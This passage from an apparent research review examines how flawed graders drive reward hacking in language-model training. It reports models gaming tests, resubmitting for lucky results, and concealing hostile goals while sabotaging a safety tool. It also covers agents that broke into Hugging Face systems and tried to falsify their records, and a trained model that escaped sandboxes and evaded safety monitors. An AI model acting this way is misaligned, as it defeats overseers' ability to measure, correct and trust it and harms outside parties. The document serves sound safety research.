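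### Several flawed graders on one task

The experiments above differ in their tasks, models and training methods, so it is hard to compare how much damage the checker errors did. Arunkumar and colleagues held these constant in the task where a model cites the features behind a decision to allow or block an action. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each of their flawed graders and tracked its true score with an exact grader.

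The exact score is based on the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of cited features that are necessary and the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. If an explanation cites eight features, including all three necessary ones, the shares are 0.375 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision would give this explanation full marks.

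The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Its final scores on 96 held-out cases were as follows, with two numbers where the researchers ran the training twice:

| Grader used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Applies rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.865 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
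| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Checks whether the relevant features are included | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks whether the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |

Training on the exact reward raised the score to a mean of 0.871. The two graders that ignore padding reported high scores even when the true score was much lower. In the first run with the grader that checked for sufficient features, the reported score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The grader that checked for relevant features reported 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

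When the grader checked only the decision, 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal, because nearly every decision was already right. The true score drifted slightly downwards.

Three imperfect graders did little harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly. The model judge gave somewhat inaccurate scores, but training on it worked about as well as training on the exact reward. The grader with a missing rule underrated many explanations, but shifting every score by the same amount doesn't affect GRPO-style training.

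Random misreading can make a model worse, not just slow its learning. With a 15% chance of misreading each feature, about 80% of rollouts contained at least one misread feature, and the model finished below its starting score. In the same setting without gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, the score collapsed to 0.083. The amount of noise a run can tolerate therefore depends partly on its optimiser.

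Arunkumar and colleagues found that damage was roughly proportional to the grader's selection error multiplied by the share of steps that gave any signal. When that product was the same, graders that overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated them. Overrating rewards a flaw that the policy can learn to produce, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

The direction of these effects replicated more consistently than their size. The team repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several settings. The sufficiency grader caused damage in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Changing the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of training didn't explain the difference. No model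 had more than 4 billion parameters, and several of the original results came from a single run.

### When learning on one question affects another

A policy uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding a wrong answer on one question may make it more likely on others. Training on questions where the checker rejects that answer counteracts this effect. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the balance between the two effects in a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer.

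Suppose the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question, and each question affects the others equally. Let V be the policy's average reward, and let u be the share of questions on which the checker accepts the wrong answer. Its advantage, before any division by the standard deviation, is 1 − V on questions that accept it and −V on questions that reject it. The average push is

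u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the average reward is 0.5, an answer that the checker accepts on 20% of questions gets a push of −0.3 on average, and one that it accepts on 80% gets +0.3. Learning that carries over between questions therefore makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely. Once training raises the average reward to 0.9, the push on the second answer also becomes negative, at −0.1.

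Real policies don't give a wrong answer equally often on every question. The effect on training depends on how much of the answer's probability falls on questions where the checker accepts it, with more weight on questions that strongly influence each other. If the policy gives the answer almost only on those questions, the checker rarely rejects it, so training does little to suppress it, even when u is small.

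Li and colleagues tested how training changes when a checker accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. They used 64 single-digit multiplication problems and had the checker accept one wrong answer on each. This kept its error rate constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the answers that the checker would accept were wrong. GRPO lowered this percentage by about 10 points when every problem had a different wrong answer, but raised it by about 66 points when all 64 had the same one. When each problem had a separate copy of the model, the effect no longer depended on how many problems shared a wrong answer.

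Which errors a developer fixes can therefore matter more than how many. In another test, the checker accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one shared by all the problems and one unique to that problem. Removing the shared answer eliminated as many errors as removing the unique ones, but it left the model 8 points more accurate at the smallest learning rate that still maximised the checker's reward, and 38 points more accurate at a larger one.

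A KL penalty reduced both the suppression and the amplification by keeping the mix of accepted answers close to the starting model's. When each problem had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%. In a related result for larger groups of outputs, Moya and colleagues prove that accepted errors can take a growing share of rewards when the updates that favour right outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors.

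These results could explain why earlier experiments disagree. In one, the checker accepted the word "python" as an answer to every question, whereas a gap in one task's tests rarely helps with another task. Li and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind but haven't measured it in a language model. Their model had only 101,706 parameters, and they planted the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. When training was stable, accepting a wrong answer on more problems consistently led to more hacking, but whether hacking rose or fell from its starting level depended on the learning rate.

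### Why random rewards improved Qwen models

Random rewards are the extreme case of checker error, with J at zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them still produced almost three-quarters of the MATH-500 improvement that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition. Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations.

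Shao and co-authors attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. Without clipping, the updates should cancel, because a random reward is as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it. With clipping, a token at probability 0.9 can still rise to 1, but the updates stop pushing it down once it reaches 0.72. This favours whatever the model already tends to write. For this Qwen model, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which correlates with correct answers in mathematics.

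The second explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems in pre-training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of the problem text in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination alone doesn't explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers, so it may work together with clipping.

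A third group of researchers argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that the gains from random rewards depend on how strong the model is. They found these gains in models outside the Qwen family too, which contamination of Qwen's data can't explain. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the dispute remains open.

The dispute casts some doubt on other findings in this area, because 44 of the survey's 46 policy-training studies use a Qwen model. This doubt applies less to Lv's result than to most. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when rewards were flipped on half the questions, so training on arbitrary rewards can't alone explain the rise to 72.0% with 40% flipped. Many other experiments lack such a comparison. Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a run with random rewards and testing on problems published after the model's training data was collected.

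## Reward hacking in frontier models and how far it spreads

Most experiments on checker errors used small models, and in many experiments the researchers planted the errors. Frontier developers train much larger models that can run commands and use tools for hours, and the flaws in their graders are accidental. Evidence about these models comes mainly from the developers' reports and a few outside evaluators, who depend on the developers for access.

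### What the hacks look like

Some hacks fit a program to its tests, as in the Fibonacci function with three stored values. Others change the grader, for example by editing the test file or overwriting the recorded score. Still others search for the answer key. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website or in a project's version history, but hacks have become more complex as models have improved. In one case, an agent (a model that acts through tools) had to recreate a software package. It gained access to the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its written reasoning, the agent raised the possibility of a "grading integrity issue" and then dismissed it.

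METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

A model can also exploit noise in a measurement. *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case in which the model repeated a measurement to try to get a favourable result. Its notes included "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Random errors do limited harm when a checker grades each output once, but a policy that can resubmit its work and keep the best result can exploit them. If a checker wrongly passes an output 5% of the time, nine independent attempts give a 37% chance of at least one pass.

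### How often current models hack

The AI safety start-up Gray Swan has launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates over 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
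| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, while open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but the poor results of Nvidia's models show no sign of favouritism.

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance within these scenarios, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the tasks a model might face. One hack in 25 single runs would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated runs or partial scoring. Repeating a scenario adds little variety. A rate near 63% could come from a model that hacks in most runs of every scenario, or from one that nearly always hacks in 16 scenarios and never in the other nine. The rate also depends on how many scenarios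 offer a loophole, so it doesn't show how often a user would encounter a hack in ordinary work.

The wording of the prompt can also change the hacking rate, but telling a model not to cheat is not a reliable substitute for fixing the grader. According to hugobowne's digest, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, and 20.0% of the time when the prompt told it not to hack. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, the same change lowered the rate only from 45.0% to 37.5%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a test in which a model hacked 80% of the time under the original prompt. When asked to use only methods the task's designer probably intended, it hacked 95% of the time.

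A low rate is also hard to interpret if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, but OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of such results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% rate, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. It was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The 0.8% may reflect a real improvement, better recognition of tests, or both.

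### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate then depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating:

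| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 23 times the lowest. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which understates ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most.

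METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. A non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

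A rising reward during a training run is also ambiguous, because it can come from solved tasks or from hacks. Finding fewer hacks doesn't necessarily resolve the ambiguity. METR found Sol's overt cheating fairly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehaved much less visibly, METR would worry that training had taught them to evade detection.

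### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the agents communicated through an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

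Impossible tasks were a major factor. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of the 198 had no solution because nobody could exploit the target software through the specified vulnerability.

Accounts differ on why the agents carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to complete their evaluations. In its post, OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues at METR and Redwood Research concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal the answer key.

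The course of events supports their reading of the attack itself. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a second check on whether an agent had found the flag in the intended way, and they hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's account adds that some agents continued the attack days after they had found the correct flag. The two accounts are compatible if agents first looked outside their assigned environments to find solutions, and hundreds of them continued because they expected the second check.

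OpenAI's version of the grader had no second check. It would have accepted the flags the agents already had, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The agents were responding to a grader they had inferred from a published paper, so an error rate measured on the real grader would not have predicted their behaviour. Making the real grader stricter would not have removed their motive for the attack, because they already expected a stricter grader.

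The agents also tried to falsify the evidence they thought the scorer would use. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. The exact percentages are uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

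They did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI believes this may have contributed to the incident.

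OpenAI's technical report gives two examples of training tasks that were accidentally impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. It reasoned for a long time, then tried and failed to get around the restriction on internet access. Four days later, an agent that lacked a database file left a note asking other agents to upload it. A rollout can pass tasks like these only through a hack or a grading error, and GRPO reinforces such rare passes most strongly.

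### Sabotage and deceit after learning to hack

Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) warns that rewards a model can game may reinforce misaligned behaviour and cause undesired generalisation. The harm would then extend beyond the flawed tasks themselves, where hacking mainly wastes training and makes scores misleading. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in November 2025, in a study described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments.

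The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then gave a harmless answer about wanting to help people. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

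After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming work. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, was more effective. Prompts that encouraged hacking greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings against hacking made it much worse.

The proposed explanation is that when a model hacks despite a prohibition, the reward reinforces breaking rules as well as the hack. If the prompt permits the hack, the model breaks no rule, so training is less likely to link cheating with deception and sabotage. Anthropic already uses such prompts in training Claude, as a backstop for hacks it fails to detect. The prompt does not fix the grader, so the model can still earn rewards without learning the intended task.

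The researchers supplied the hints, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover these hacks unaided. Experiments outside Anthropic's production training suggest that the spread of misalignment also depends on how the model learns about the hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found the most egregious misalignment when the prompt described the hacks, but a higher overall rate in some runs that introduced them through fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

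Training a model on mild reward hacks can lead it to more harmful ones, even without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on hacks that did little harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would do serious harm, though all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure.

A rewarded habit can also pass from one model to the next. MIRI describes an OpenAI reward model that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention such creatures. OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on these models' outputs, and several models ended up with the same habit.

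### A model that misbehaves when graded

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied what might have happened if Anthropic had not tried to keep hackable tasks out of its training. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 of the company's own environments, each of which combines a task with its tools and grader. Each environment had either been hacked in a real training run or failed a review for hackability.

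They called the result Hacker-Opus and tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' infrastructure to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring.

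The checkpoint from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. That comparison alone can't separate the effect of flawed environments from that of more reinforcement learning. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a second comparison, with several of Anthropic's public models. These had gone through reinforcement learning with more quality control, and they misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. A language model simulated the results of every tool call, so the tests measured which actions Hacker-Opus would attempt but not whether they would have worked against real defences.

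Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader, or when misconduct would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it could be induced to comply when the grader was clearly visible and the model was told in the prompt that it would be graded.

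This pattern makes the problem hard to detect. Qi and colleagues report that normal behavioural evaluations gave little indication that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. The confinement is also less reassuring for agents than for chatbots, because a programming project usually has tests and a review process, and a model might treat either as a grader.

### What could explain the difference

The two Anthropic results are more similar than they first appear. After MacDiarmid's team applied human feedback, their model also behaved well in conversation and badly in programming work. The main difference is that MacDiarmid's model sabotaged a safety tool and concealed hostile goals with no obvious reward, while Qi's team found no research sabotage.

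The starting model may explain part of this. MacDiarmid's team began with a pretrained model, while Hacker-Opus was trained from a checkpoint that already avoided unauthorised attacks. The effects of earlier training in good conduct may have persisted wherever the flawed environments did not reward misconduct. Anthropic reports that adding training environments designed for alignment substantially reduced both hacking and reward seeking.

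How the model interprets cheating could also matter. Astral Codex Ten compares Hacker-Opus with a 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which a model trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. The effect disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code for a cybersecurity class. Hacker-Opus may similarly have treated hacking a grader as a legitimate part of training. The inoculation experiment, which changed the prompt and observed the effect, supports this explanation. But the explanation fits less well with Hacker-Opus attacking systems it had described as real.

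Another possibility is that the flawed environments taught Hacker-Opus a conditional strategy. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model forming a representation of the grader and basing its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking alone would not lead a model to misbehave where it detected no grader.

Astral Codex Ten summarises a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that draws a related distinction between reflexes and plans. Reflexes, such as a clickbait style, carry over from training to ordinary use. Plans depend on a goal, so a plan to fool a grader appears only when there is a grader to fool. The theory explains Qi's results but not the weakened safety tool in MacDiarmid's study. The two studies differ in their starting models, environments and tests, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

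### What the companies changed in training

In February 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, which it had learned to do in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also adding many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

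By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they had been fixed and given a new certification. It also added protections against accidentally training on the model's reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its intentions.

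Some flawed environments still got through, including some that automated monitors had flagged but human reviewers had dismissed as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic also paused higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier that detects attempts to escape. It modified the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading detection. Most reinforcement learning has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain closed until someone reviews them manually.

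OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, delayed its frontier reinforcement-learning runs and accelerated its alignment training. It is also isolating its sandboxes more strictly and using more computation to monitor models' reasoning. To address the pressure that impossible tasks create, it is developing ways for a model to alert a person instead of continuing to search for a solution.

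Anthropic believes that its quality control probably prevented worse incidents and that the remaining flaws may have contributed to those that occurred. The Hacker-Opus experiment makes this plausible, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own work. The company does not regard cheating in training as the sole cause, and in a later analysis it could not identify a single root cause. It also acknowledged that its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such misalignment, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution.

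## Auditing a signal before and during training

Anthropic's pre-release audits examined finished models. A developer can also audit the training signal itself by checking selected outputs against the intended objective, using a source more trusted than the grader, such as a person, a stricter program or a stronger model. Checking every rollout this way usually costs too much, so the developer has to decide which outputs to check and when.

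### Scoring outputs of known quality

The audit that takes the least work tests the grader alone, without the policy. The developer prepares outputs of known quality, runs the grader on them and computes its selection error, which is how often it ranks the worse of two outputs higher. The developer also computes the average of the grader's score minus the true score. A positive average means that the grader errs towards accepting.

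Arunkumar and colleagues audited their graders this way on 60 cases in which the task was to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action. For each case, software generated explanations that were faithful, incomplete, padded with extra features, attached to the wrong decision or based only on irrelevant features. The range matters because, without padded explanations, the audit would not have exposed the two graders that ignore padding.

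At the start of training, the model judge gave the policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731, so the researchers informally expected the policy to hack it. In the audit, which used prepared explanations, the judge's selection error was only 0.090, and it scored slightly too low, by 0.067. Consistent with the audit, the policy trained against the judge finished about level with policies trained on the exact reward, though this was a single run. Because the judge was too generous on the policy's outputs but too harsh on the prepared explanations, a developer should measure the direction of a grader's error on both.

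Measuring how often rewards differ within a group during a short pilot run shows whether training will stall because all rollouts earn the same reward. Selection error doesn't provide this information.

Together, these measurements predicted the kind of failure better than its size. Arunkumar and colleagues audited the graders on the training cases only once the original runs had finished, so they fitted the formula linking selection error to damage after the fact. They wrote down predictions before the later runs, in which the padding recurred but did much less damage. An audit of the grader alone also can't predict differences that come from the policy's starting ability. In one comparison, extra fine-tuning raised the starting score of Phi-3.5-mini from 0.672 to 0.764, and the damage from the same grader rose from 0.017, which was indistinguishable from zero, to 0.087.

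### Sampling the starting policy

The next audit uses outputs from the model about to be trained. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model, or 4,000 per model across the 250 training tasks, and ran them against both the original tests and the larger suite. A task's leakiness was the share that failed the larger suite among the programs that passed its original tests.

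Leakiness predicted on which tasks training would reward failing programs. Its rank correlation with the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 0.80 for the Qwen model, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings are identical.) On the 77 tasks the audit flagged for Qwen, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks.

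The audit missed some leaky tasks because it had too few samples. Training rollouts later exposed gaps in 74 tasks that had looked clean, with a median of 14 passing programs each in the audit. If none of 14 passing programs fails the larger suite, the true failure rate could still be as high as 23%. With four programs, it could be as high as 60%. Developers can reduce this problem by adding training rollouts to the audit as they arrive.

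The leakiness of the tests did not predict how much ability a model would lose. On new tasks with leaky tests, the Qwen model finished slightly behind after training on the original tests, but a DeepSeek model finished 1.4 points ahead.

The same kind of sampling can assess trigger phrases. Egashira and colleagues graded 10,240 outputs with a perfect checker to measure how common each candidate phrase was and whether it accompanied right answers. This helps only developers who already suspect which phrases the grader overrates.

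### Searching for wrong outputs that pass

If the policy writes a phrase that triggers a wrong score once in 1,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. A search looks for such triggers deliberately. For programs, a model can attack the tests, as in Rajan's audits. For model judges, Gupta and Joshi report that tokens found by Li, Wu and Liu raised the false-positive rate above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. These rates are an upper bound, because a policy might never write those tokens. More realistic additions to an answer produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama, and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

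A failed search for exploits doesn't show that a grader is safe. Gupta and Joshi describe a process reward model that withstood attacks guided by its gradients, but a policy still learned to exploit it during training. They also report a simple test for this kind of problem, which is to rephrase a policy's responses and see how much of its reward gain disappears. For a policy trained against a process reward model, 43% of the gain disappeared, which suggests that much of it came from wording.

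An audit also goes out of date as the policy improves. In one study in the survey, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That comparison did not involve reinforcement learning, but it is a good reason to repeat the audit during training.

### Why the reward curve is not enough

A rising reward shows only that the grader is accepting more outputs. Moya and colleagues divide outputs into correct ones, hacks (wrong outputs that the checker accepts) and rejected ones. Let p be the share of all outputs that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. The average reward is p, while the share of correct outputs is p(1 − q). Suppose training raises p from 0.50 to 0.80:

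| | Accepted, p | Hacked share, q | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| After, if q rises to 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| After, if q rises to 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

The reward curve is the same in both outcomes, but the policy gets better in one and worse in the other. At any moment, correctness falls when

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

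The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up a larger share of accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more outputs.

Whether hacks gain share depends on how the model's parameters link the three groups. For each group, there is a direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of the group fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct outputs, s_H for hacks and s_N for rejected outputs. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, hacks gain share if and only if

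(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct ones. For example, learning to write short programs that run without errors might help the stored-values Fibonacci function more than a correct loop. Negative leakage works against hacks. The other term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because hacks contribute more to the reward gradient as they become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

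In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer and one hack, which are both accepted, and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. Training then increases the share of whichever accepted answer is more common. In a simulation where answers shared features, the reward rose whether the initial hacked share was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Correctness rose at 0.1, rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell throughout at 0.5.

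### Different objectives, identical records

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone doesn't contain enough information to detect hacks, even if it includes every prompt, rollout, reward, probability and gradient. Detecting them also requires some information from outside the record about which outputs are correct.

Suppose two developers use the three Fibonacci tests to train copies of the same model, with the same prompts, training method and random choices. Developer A needs the right values only for 0, 1 and 10, so every accepted program is correct. Developer B needs a function that works for every n, so the stored-values function is a hack.

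The two models start out identical, so they write the same programs, receive the same rewards from the checker, and get the same updates. They are therefore still identical at the next step, and by induction the two training records are the same throughout. A monitor that uses only the record must produce the same result for both developers, so it either raises a false alarm for Developer A or misses the hacks for Developer B.

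Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. For any accepted output, two possible definitions of correctness produce the same record but disagree about whether the output is correct. A monitor that judges the output based on that record must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the definitions.

The same argument limits what a correction can guarantee. Suppose the policy produces two kinds of accepted output, X and Y, only one of which is correct. The correction has to make the incorrect kind rarer without making the correct kind rarer. A correction based only on the record can't guarantee this both when X is correct and when Y is. This applies to a KL penalty too, since it depends only on the policy and a reference model.

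### How far the proof reaches

The proof's most important assumption is that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. In practice, a programmer who reads the stored-values function can see that it won't work for every n, because the programmer has knowledge of the task that isn't in the record. The proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible definition of correctness, but a monitor with some knowledge of the task may still work well.

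Moya and colleagues also assume that the checker accepts every correct output. Real checkers reject some, but the proof's result about the monitor still holds because the pairs of definitions it uses remain possible. These rejections do make a correction less promising, because the policy can produce fewer hacks and also fewer correct outputs overall.

The analysis also assumes a fixed checker, but developers often add tests during a run. New tests can help if they reflect knowledge of the task that the old ones lacked. Finally, the condition for hacks to gain share assumes exact gradients, which real training only approximates. The proof about identical records doesn't need this assumption, because it covers any training method that uses only the record and random choices.

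### Correcting training with audits

An audit supplies the missing information by revealing whether an accepted output is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audited hacks to estimate which parameter change would make hacks more likely, then push the parameters the opposite way. That push alone can make correct outputs rarer too, as it initially did in one of their simulations. They therefore remove the part of it that lies along the reward gradient:

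correction = −λ × (hack gradient with its component along the reward gradient removed)

where λ sets the strength. To first order, the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. Accepted outputs are either correct or hacks, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct outputs. It has to be strong enough to outweigh whatever push towards hacks comes from the reward.

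They tested the method on a task where Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. The model had already been fine-tuned on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the results on test prompts were:

| Training | Correct |
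|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With every accepted output audited | 97.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted outputs audited | 95.2% |

Under GRPO alone, the checker accepted 99.4% of outputs, so the reward curve would have looked almost perfect.

The experiment's conditions favoured the method. The model was small, the audit labels were right and the hint encouraged one kind of hack, so each audited hack was informative about the others. With many unrelated hacks, a sample could miss the rare ones. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs is also a lot of work. If a run has 256 rollouts per step and accepts nearly all of them, it needs about 64 audits per step. A run can audit fewer outputs if it selects them at random and gives the audited hacks more weight, but the estimated correction becomes noisier.

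### Independent graders and controls

A developer who only wants to detect hacking needs far fewer audits. If 1% of accepted outputs are hacks, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the auditor still has to recognise it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether frontier models could tell accepted programs with real bugs from correct ones without running them. When small models had written the programs, GPT-5.6 scored the buggy program higher in about 4% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 10% to 12%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged their own programs, the error rates rose to 38% and 36%. Swapping the judges didn't help much, as error rates ranged from about 36% to 41% across the four combinations of judge and author. The test was exploratory and used one set of programming tasks. It suggests that a strong model can audit a much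 weaker one, but that frontier developers may have no model that can audit their own models' programs well enough just by reading them.

The trusted source also needs checking. In the same project, the estimated share of wrongly accepted programs that had real bugs fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%, as reviewers found more cases where the larger test suite was wrong.

Auditing only accepted outputs would miss false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the answers a rule rejects to a small model, estimates the false-negative rate and corrects the training updates for it. When the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the method raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2.

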